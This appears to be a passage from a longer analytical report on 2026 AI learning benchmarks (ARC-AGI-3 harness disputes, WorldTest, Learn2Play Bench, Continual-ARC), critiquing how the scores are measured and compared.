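The games also rely on conventions that no infant knows, although the list of core knowledge is meant to give every player the same starting point. Each game has levels that get harder, and the first one teaches the basics. One level of ls20 gives the player three lives. A counter in r11l shows how many moves the player has made or has left. tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's documentation maps the first four keys to up, down, left and right. Anyone who has played video games will expect most of this, even without a letter or a picture of a key on the screen.

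The people who build AI agents have played such games too, and they can use this experience to reduce the number of actions their agents take. Banwait's program compares every object on the screen with eight roles that objects tend to have in games. It gives the model its best guess for each object, along with a quick way to test it. Many guesses are wrong, but a wrong guess wastes at most about one action, and a right one may save dozens. Knowing how people design games was enough for Banwait to write the program without having seen the hidden games.

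Chollet's formula counts both priors and experience against a system, but ARC-AGI-3's action count measures only experience during the test. An agent that has practised on thousands of similar games will need fewer actions and score higher, although by Chollet's measure it may have shown less intelligence. ARC Prize has to limit such preparation by other means, mainly by hiding unusual games and leaving specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard.

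The human study could not show how much the games depend on habits that players share with the designers, because the participants were people in San Francisco, who are as familiar with video games as the designers are. ARC Prize could repeat part of the study with people who have hardly ever played video games. Core knowledge would be a fair description of what the games assume if these people solved them in about as many actions as the original participants. If they needed far more, part of the human baseline, and part of any agent's score, would reflect experience with video games.

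## ARC-AGI-3 results in 2026 and the dispute over harnesses

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on its hidden games. By November the best score was 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, and a large part from changes to the harness, particularly to what it lets a model remember. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about what a harness should do in a fair test.

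### The rule against special preparation

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways developers could raise a score without making their model better at anything else. Task-specific overfitting relies on knowledge of particular public games. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting prepares an agent for this type of game in general, without knowledge of any hidden game, by training it on imitations or building suitable strategies and tools into its harness.

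ARC Prize therefore decided that its official leaderboard would show only scores on hidden games, and only for models that companies offer through a general-purpose interface. Every model would get the same few sentences of instructions and no tools. ARC Prize compared this to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time. A company can still train its model on similar games, or let the model use tools behind the interface, where ARC Prize cannot see them.

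An early experiment supported the policy. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

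The example does not quite support that conclusion. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness apparently worked on one new game and failed on another, which may simply be harder. The experiment shows that the same model can appear very bad or very good at a game depending on its harness, but it cannot show whether the Duke harness helped because it contained knowledge about ARC-AGI-3 or because it supplied something any agent would need.

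### What the model forgot between moves

Official scores rose slowly at first. At launch, the four models on the leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. This result puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low scores to the official harness. Sol reasons in private messages before it replies, and the harness discarded those messages after every action, keeping only the model's earlier moves and some brief notes. When the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than 42 frames. The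 sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the model would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning messages in the conversation. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

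The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the harder semi-private games. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public one, Sol would have reached only about 22% on the semi-private games. Opus 5 had also quadrupled the record without any change of settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning. For example, the model translated games into algebraic notation, and it solved five games that no model had solved before.

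OpenAI found the two settings by studying Sol's failures on ARC-AGI-3, so its developers used some knowledge of the test, but very little. Each setting is either on or off, so choosing one of the four combinations conveys at most two bits of information. Everything else the model remembered under the new settings was something it had seen or worked out for itself during the game.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offered to all its customers and had not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but thought this tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the costs.

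His rule depends on a harness's origin, which is easier to check than its contents. But a company could still train its model to write especially good summaries of games like these and then offer the improved summaries to every customer. The setting would count as general under the rule, even though the company had prepared it for the test. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

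ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the two "answer different evaluation questions".

Even the Standard harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a revised prompt that explicitly invites models to carry context forward. Clearer instructions may therefore account for a small part of the improvement since March.

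In September ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. The table shows each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
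| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. A likely reason is that under the Standard harness, the model has to rebuild much of its understanding at every move, so it matters how well it does this each time. The repeated rebuilding would also explain why the Standard runs cost more.

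Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so the benefit must have come mostly from a better record of the game or from thinking in the model's visible replies. A result from the 2026 contest also suggests that the record is valuable. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's paper prize for a method that gives a model its complete history of observations and actions and lets it search that history with code.

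Constantin's title is overstated, because a comparable harness helped the previous model much less. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, on the easier public games.

| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

Changing the model changed the score by at least 49 points, while changing the harness changed it by 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the two effects. As Constantin points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

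Other companies soon reported similar scores. The next table combines figures from the ARC Prize results page with the Standard scores that Faisal gives for the later models. All are for semi-private games. ARC Prize does not say which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, since the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
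|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. Under the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra leads and Gemini 4 Argon is almost level with Fable 5.2.

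ARC Prize argues that a common harness treats all models alike and exposes weaknesses that a company's own software might hide. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning, so a model that keeps poor notes has a real weakness. The argument against a common harness is that hardly anyone uses the models this way. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier private reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others, even though it applies the same rules to all of them.

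The adapter score seems to be better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. A model hasn't failed to learn just because the software deleted its reasoning, and general memory functions give it almost no information about the games. The Standard score is more useful for comparing how models cope with little memory.

Not every model improved. The ARC Prize results page lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and 2.6%. Evidently, a model can do well on puzzles that show all their evidence at once and still do poorly at games in which it has to find the evidence. Some of the gap may again be due to the harness, which the page does not specify.

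### Harnesses designed around the public games

Outside developers had meanwhile built harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, which has a model work roughly as follows:

1. Decide which cells form objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts what each action will do.
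3. Check the program against everything observed so far, and correct it where it is wrong.
4. Search for a plan inside the program, then try it in the game.

Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. These figures are somewhat too high because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. An agent meeting a game for the first time gets only one attempt. If each attempt were equally likely to score 60 or 100, the average would be 80 for a single attempt but 90 under this rule, even without a stronger model or more reasoning.

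Little of Schema's method is specific to any one game. HYDRA, the agent from DARPA's programme, also compared predictions with events and repaired its model of the world. GPT-6 Astra does something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed it writing a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track the state. This fits the prediction in *ARC-AGI-3* that good ideas from harnesses would end up inside models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

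Knowledge of a test can still enter a harness through an assumption that looks general. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a harness that also writes a program for each game and tracks which actions have uncertain effects. If the same action on the same type of object has two different results, the harness treats this as a sign that the model has overlooked some condition. That inference is right for ARC-AGI-3, where the games involve no chance, and people who knew this built it into the harness, so the agent does not have to discover it. In a game with dice, the same inference would send the agent looking for a cause that does not exist.

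OPINE-World scored 78.4% with Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5 on the public games, and removing the part that tracks uncertainty lowered its score by 20 points. Courtis and colleagues blocked the agent's access to the internet and the games' source code so that it could not look up solutions, but its designers could still know what the games were like. They compare their results with scores of 1.5% and 0.5% for the models alone. Those two scores are close to the models' official scores on the semi-private games, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

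In another case, Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced. The result shows that Gemini, the weaker model, could follow instructions, but not that it could have worked out the games by itself. A developer who writes hints into a harness gives an agent the same kind of help.

Less specialized tools have produced a wide range of results. An agent built with Strands Agents, a general-purpose kit, had a reported score of 99.95% with a design that stores the history in a log the agent can consult. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports 20.54% for an agent that revises its own skills as it plays, against 8.25% for another self-improving agent with the same model and interface. Neither agent had access to the rules or other special information about the games. The Strands result suggests that a model may not need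 a harness made for these games, but it comes from the public set, which developers can study for as long as they like.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists such results separately and does not verify them. Several systems now score at or near 100% there, but so does the program that only replays human moves, so very little can be inferred from a perfect public score about how an agent achieved it. Running Schema or OPINE-World unchanged on the hidden games would be more informative. A large drop in score would show that their designers had fitted them to the public games, although some of the drop would be due to the hidden games being harder.

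### The offline contest

The 2026 Kaggle contest came close to that experiment. Entrants could tailor their systems to ARC-AGI-3 as much as they wanted, but the systems then had to play hidden games without internet access. One winner of the interim prizes that ARC Prize awarded in June said that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The winner's harness could propose several actions, choose between them and restrict itself to safe moves under uncertainty, but it scored best with all of these features turned off.

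Frieder describes one of the strongest final entries, which scored 75.56 on the leaderboard visible during the contest. It ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remained available when the conversation grew too long and had to restart. It did not train the model on the test games, so it kept what it learned about them only in the conversation or the files.

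Beforehand, Frieder recorded the agent's play and trained the model further on the recordings, and one submission switched to the retrained version after six hours. Such training can teach an agent to experiment carefully in any setting or teach it what ARC-AGI-3 games are usually like, and either will raise its score on more ARC-AGI-3 games.

According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

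These results weaken the March 2026 claim that specially built systems do not carry over to unseen games. Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 completed much of the contest's games with a fairly small model, even though those games share few mechanics with the public ones. The entrants had never seen the contest games, but they had still prepared for the genre. That is a reason to list contest systems separately from general models on the leaderboard, as ARC Prize does.

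### Faster than the people who succeeded

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. In a statement published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, the 96% figure covers the levels Astra completed in the run with the adapter at maximum effort, so it does not describe Astra under the Standard harness.

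Astra was faster than most of the successful players, since that median leaves out people who got stuck. The count also includes exploratory moves. Blind trial and error would have taken far more actions, and a stored solution could have helped only if the hidden games had leaked. The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a new game of this type from few observations and use them well.

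The result is weaker evidence that Astra learns faster than people. A model can work through a long plan before it presses a key, while the human participants had reasons to hurry. An action count also combines the actions used to discover the rules with those used to carry out a plan. Suppose a typical person needs 20 actions to understand a level and 20 to complete it. Agent X, trained on thousands of similar games, guesses the rules after 2 actions and needs 18 more to finish. Agent Y, which has had no such training, explores for 10 actions and then finds a route that takes only 10. Both use half as many actions as the person, roughly Astra's average, but only Y has shown that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of game.

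Familiarity with games did not help earlier models much. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models sometimes mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game for a different game from their training data. They also saw correctly what an action did without inferring a general rule, or finished a level without learning from their success. Astra's explicit rules seem to address the failure to infer general rules. But the benchmark had been public for more than five months when Astra appeared, long enough for a developer to train a model on imitations of it, and such training could also have produced this habit of writing down rules.

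New games that break the conventions of the genre would help separate the two explanations. For example, a level might get easier as it goes on, or an object that looks like an exit might undo the player's progress. ARC Prize would have to test people on these games too, since people share many of the same expectations. If Astra's action counts rose much more than people's, its earlier advantage would have depended on knowing how such games usually work.

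A second test would change the interface and drop the coloured grid, the levels and the fixed set of keys. It could also introduce chance. Buntz reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that its games are bounded and deterministic and that a perfect score is not proof of AGI. An agent that still needed fewer actions than people would have shown a more general ability to learn. In a related result, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The game was new to the model, but it is a sequel, and players had already discussed this family of games at length.

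## Hidden-rule benchmarks that measure learning over time

ARC-AGI-3's action count combines the actions an agent spends finding a game's rules with those it spends applying them. Three recent benchmarks are designed to separate what an agent learns during a test from what it already knew. WorldTest sets a task only after the agent has finished exploring. Learn2Play Bench tracks scores over repeated attempts at games with strange rules. Continual-ARC compares an agent with a copy of itself that forgets everything.

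### Exploring without a reward

An agent that learns by pursuing a reward may learn a route to that reward and little else about its surroundings. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore propose a test, WorldTest, that begins without one:

1. The evaluator tells the agent what type of task will follow, but none of the details.
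2. The agent explores the environment without a goal or a score. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The evaluator makes a new environment out of the first one by changing a rule, hiding part of the picture or adding a goal.
4. The agent acts in the new environment, and only this second phase counts towards its score.

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, which include simulated plants and sandcastles, games in the style of Atari, and board games such as Nim. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

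- Masked-frame prediction: the agent watches a recording with parts of the grid hidden and picks which of six pictures completes the last frame.
- Change detection: one rule changes during play, and the agent has to identify the first moment at which the change shows.
- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, this time without resets.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Because some participants made little effort, the human score for a problem is the 80th percentile of those attempts. These scores averaged 90.2%. The table gives the models' percentage scores and, where known, the success rate of random play.

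| Player | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Random play | – | 16.7 | 39.9 | – |

Random play reached the planning goals more often than any of the five models in the original study. It had up to 1,000 steps per attempt, probably far more than the models took, but its success still shows that many of the goals require little understanding. Warrier and colleagues later added Opus 4.6 to check whether newer models had caught up, and it was the only model that did better than random play. Opus 4.6 belongs to the generation of models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, so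 the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

The scoring also favors humans, because on a task that is either right or wrong, the 80th percentile gives full marks if at least five of the 20 attempts succeed. An agent with a 30% chance of solving each problem would score 30% on single attempts but about 76% under this rule. The models had one attempt per problem, so part of the gap comes from the scoring. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since a real model succeeds repeatedly on some problems and never on others. In 12 of the 43 worlds, every model scored zero on all three tasks.

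People and models also explored differently. Resetting and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of each model's in the original study. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, like an experimenter who wants to change one thing at a time. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19–0.36 for the models.

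An agent can miss a hidden rule by not waiting, as Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show. The grid contained a single blue cell, which moved when Claude pressed the arrow keys, though often in the wrong direction. Claude concluded that the keys controlled the cell in an odd way, but in the test recording the cell moved without any key presses. Claude's notes record no attempt to do nothing and watch.

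Poor exploration only partly explains the models' failures. The original five models triggered 69–83% of the worlds' conditional rules at least once, compared with 93% for people, but still failed most of the tasks. Warrier and colleagues found that models often kept using a rule they had inferred after identifying evidence against it. Even a program with access to each world's exact rules scored below the human figure on all three types of task, partly because its planner searched only ten steps ahead.

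The wording of the instructions can also affect scores. On a sample of eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% depending on the prompt.

### Rules that contradict common sense

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but uses rules that an agent is unlikely to know or guess. It introduces 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately perverse. In a game about office life, the player earns promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, reads the result of each action, and gets a score at the end of each episode. It may carry experience into the next episode, but the model is not retrained.

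Ten of the games repeat exactly. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change every episode but the underlying rule stays the same. In *Poisoner*, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes are fixed but whose menu changes. The agent can apply what it has learned about the king's tastes to the next menu, but not a habit of picking the first dish.

Agents play three separate trials of each game, with five episodes per trial for the fifteen easier games and ten for the five harder ones. Each harder game counts three times as much as an easier one, so the two groups have equal weight. Li and colleagues scale the scores so that 100 is the best possible result in most of the games. In the table, "best" is the highest score in each trial, averaged over trials. "Gain" is the average score in the last two episodes of a trial minus the average in the first two, with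 three episodes used instead of two in ten-episode trials.

| Player | Best | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
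| All human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Opus 5.5 scored highest, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most. All the models in the table used the same harness, OpenCode. With Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, Opus 5 reached a best score of 81.8 and a gain of 27.1, overtaking the newer Opus 5.5, which ran in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 with OpenAI's Codex.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players scored higher than any agent. But they chose these top players separately for each game from 21 to 30 college students, and the average student scored lower than ten of the eleven models in the study.

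Changing the games between episodes separates agents that learn a rule from agents that learn an answer. Li and colleagues ran seven models for ten episodes each on games that repeated exactly and on versions whose surface changed. Sonnet 5 improved fastest on the repeated games, by 4.9 points per episode, so a benchmark that used only those games would have ranked it as the best learner. On the changing games, it improved by only 2.2 points per episode and came second to last. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per episode.

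An agent's summary of its own experience can also limit what it learns later. In *GemForge*, where players combine ingredients to make gems, an agent tried one combination of valuable gems, which failed. Its harness then wrote an instruction never to try others of that kind, which ruled out one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, a harness that kept complete records of earlier episodes outperformed four methods that extract lessons, workflows or prompts, but some of those methods did better with Opus 5.

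### Equal final scores, different curves

Suppose that agents P and Q play five episodes of a game and both finish on 80.

| Agent | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 80 | 78.6 | 1.5 |
| Q | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

A benchmark that reported only the best or the last score would rate P and Q equal. Q's curve is evidence that it carried something useful from one episode to the next. P may have known the game already, or it may have worked out the rule in the first few moves of episode 1. Scores per episode do not distinguish these two cases. Rules such as promotion for stealing lunches make prior knowledge less likely, as long as the game is new. P's actions within episode 1 would also help, because an agent that is finding the rule has to try things that turn out not to work.

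An agent's gain also depends on how much room it has left to improve. After its first episode, P could have gained at most 24 points, while Q could have gained up to 80. Any ranking by gain therefore puts strong models at a disadvantage. Xu and Ren's plan to score adaptation by how steeply a curve rises would have the same problem.

Real differences are usually much smaller than the one between P and Q, and five episodes give a noisy curve. Li and colleagues also tested agents that forget everything between episodes. Such an agent cannot improve by learning from earlier episodes, yet the measured gain was −5.1 for Opus 5 and +0.3 for Kimi K3. Differences of a few points can therefore arise by chance or because later episodes are harder. Qwen's gain was 2.2 points higher than Opus 5.5's, which is too small a difference to show that Qwen learns better. The "best" column has a related problem,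 because the highest of several scores depends partly on luck. The forgetful version of Kimi K3 had a best score of 54.7 but a mean of 31.9.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) used a longer series of attempts and found a clearer result. It had models play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based adventure game, 10 or 30 times in a row while taking notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher, and their scores stayed flat across attempts.

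That changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. This is a better test of learning than comparing early and late playthroughs in the same series, because the agents with only two playthroughs were told to score as high as possible immediately. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped after it found a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, and Epoch AI then banned the card to measure broader learning. Finding such a card is arguably learning too, and the best human player had also used it.

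An agent may also do better the second time because it uses more tokens (units of text). In the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 completed 27.0% of the work in its first trial and 40.2% in its second, but it used more than twice as many tokens in the second. Opus 5 improved from 42.2% to 47.7% and used about 37% more tokens. Because token use rose along with the scores, these results can't show how much of the improvement came from experience.

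### Paying for feedback

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a control that deals with several of these problems. Most of its experiments use RE-ARC's generated versions of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. An agent works through a stream of 200 instances of 25 tasks. Each task appears eight times, with a new grid each time, so remembering an earlier answer does not help. A task usually returns after a few other instances, but in one case it returns after 141.

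For each instance, the agent sees the input grid and a code that identifies the task. It does not see any examples unless it buys them:

- One example pair costs 1 unit, and the agent can buy up to eight.
- A wrong answer costs 1 unit, and the eighth wrong answer ends the instance.
- Failing to solve the instance costs the full budget of 16 units.

An agent that requests three examples and gives one wrong answer before a correct one uses 4 units, or 25% of the budget, while an agent that remembers the rule from last time and applies it correctly uses none. Chollet had suggested scoring an interactive version of ARC by how much feedback an agent uses, so that it could not simply acquire skill through unlimited data.

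The control is the same agent on the same instances, with its memory wiped before each one. If the wiped agent spends a share U₀ of the budget and the learning agent spends U, the share saved is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

For example, if the wiped agent spends 40% and the learner 30%, then S = 0.25. Comparing an agent's early and late spending would be simpler but misleading. Lenton and colleagues found that an agent with no memory spent 3 to 16 percentage points more on returning tasks than on first visits, depending on the model. An agent that learned just enough to offset this increase would appear to have learned nothing.

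After the stream, the evaluators freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 instances each. The first test measures what Lenton and colleagues call memorization. It uses new instances of the 25 tasks, so the agent must have kept something more general than answers. The second measures generalization, using 100 tasks that were not in the stream. The table gives the share saved on each test for two fairly small models.

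| Model and what it keeps | Tasks from the stream | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes in a harness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, examples it has bought | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a program for each task | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, retrained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes in a harness | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, examples it has bought | 0.44 | −0.02 |
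| GLM-5.3 Flash, a program for each task | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Storing the examples saved more than letting a model write its own notes. This was partly because the harness showed GLM only six notes per instance and chose them before the next task was known. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the right rule reached it on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a task returned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in any of three harnesses with their standard instructions. With an added request to store anything that might help with a task later, it saved 42% on tasks from the stream in one harness, but still nothing measurable in the other two. With expert guidance to write a program for each task, check it and store it, it saved 62–72% in all three. These models could remember what they had learned, but they or their harnesses did not keep the right things by default.

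Only retraining measurably improved performance on new tasks. During the stream, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate the moves of GLM, which had read expert guidance that Qwen never saw. Part of the improvement came from Qwen getting better at using the harness software. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new tasks in the harness and 31 without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness, well above even its earlier score without it.

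This improvement may have come from what Qwen learned about puzzles in the stream, or from prior knowledge of ARC passed on by GLM and the writers of the guidance. Wiping Qwen's memory does not control for GLM's knowledge, and the new tasks come from ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, which may have been in GLM's training data. To separate the two explanations, one could retrain Qwen on GLM's solutions to unrelated puzzles and repeat the test. If Qwen saved nearly as much, the stream would have contributed little.

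Lenton and colleagues have only preliminary results for streams based on the two harder editions of ARC-AGI, and they have left the strongest models for later work.

### Published rules and useful expectations

All three benchmarks publish many of their environments, so developers and future models can learn the rules. Changing the menu in *Poisoner* does not help if a model has already read what the king likes. Warrier and colleagues keep some problems private, and Lenton and colleagues verify results on a private set of 50 rules. AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the candidates for this set. No person has tried the set, so low scores on it can't be compared with human results. The rules may also come more naturally to models related to Opus 5.5 than to other models.

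The tasks in the stream are public, and RE-ARC contains a solver for each one, so a program that cannot learn could answer perfectly by looking up each task by name. Lenton and colleagues prevent this by giving tasks new codes in every run. A program could still try every solver on an example, but it would have to buy the example first.

Memorized rules raise a model's final score but usually lower its measured learning, because the model scores well in its first episode and, like agent P, has little left to gain. Knowledge of the type of game can raise both the final score and the measured learning. The program that pushes every lever once in the lever world would have a steep learning curve, because it spends its first problem finding out how the levers work and then solves the rest. The curve would not show that its programmer supplied this method of learning.

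Rules that contradict common sense make memorised answers useless, but they also penalise agents for expectations that are correct almost everywhere else. Suppose promotion in a game depends on either hard work or stealing lunches. One agent is 95% sure that the rule is hard work, and another thinks the two rules are equally likely. Each time hard work fails, that failure is four times as likely under the lunch rule as under the hard-work rule. The first agent's odds in favour of hard work fall from 19 to 1 to about 4.8, 1.2 and 0.3 to 1, so it changes its mind after three failures. The second agent favours the lunch rule after one. It learns faster in this game, but in an ordinary office the first agent would be right from the start.

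Chollet would count such knowledge as a prior and allow for it when judging the agent, but scores in *Learn2Play Bench* don't account for it. Developers who know the benchmark could also tell their agents to expect the opposite of common sense, which would help in some of these games but hurt in most real work. A designer could mix rules that defy common sense with ordinary ones, without disclosing the proportions, so that agents can't rely on either expectation. The difference between an agent's results on the two kinds of rule would then show how much its expectations help or hurt it.

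## Evaluations in the real world

An evaluator can test an agent in the real world, which already mixes ordinary rules with strange ones, instead of guessing how to mix them. No developer fully knows this environment, because nobody has its generator and other people keep changing it, sometimes in response to the agent. But people have written about most of it, and language models have learned from much of that writing, so a real-world task can be very familiar to a model in outline even when its details are new.

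### Criteria for an open-world evaluation

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-world evaluation as a long, messy, real-world task that researchers judge by studying a few runs closely. "Open" here refers to the real setting and, unlike in Xu and Ren's open environments, does not require the causal rules to change.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score may overstate what an agent can do, because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on. They add that a score may be too low if the agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

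They classify evaluations by five criteria. The table applies the criteria to ARC-AGI-3 and to their first experiment, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app.

| Criterion | ARC-AGI-3 | Publishing an app |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Games in a closed simulation | Apple's live App Store |
| Complexity and duration | About 20 minutes per game for a person | Ten days, mostly waiting |
| Number of tasks | 135 games | 1 |
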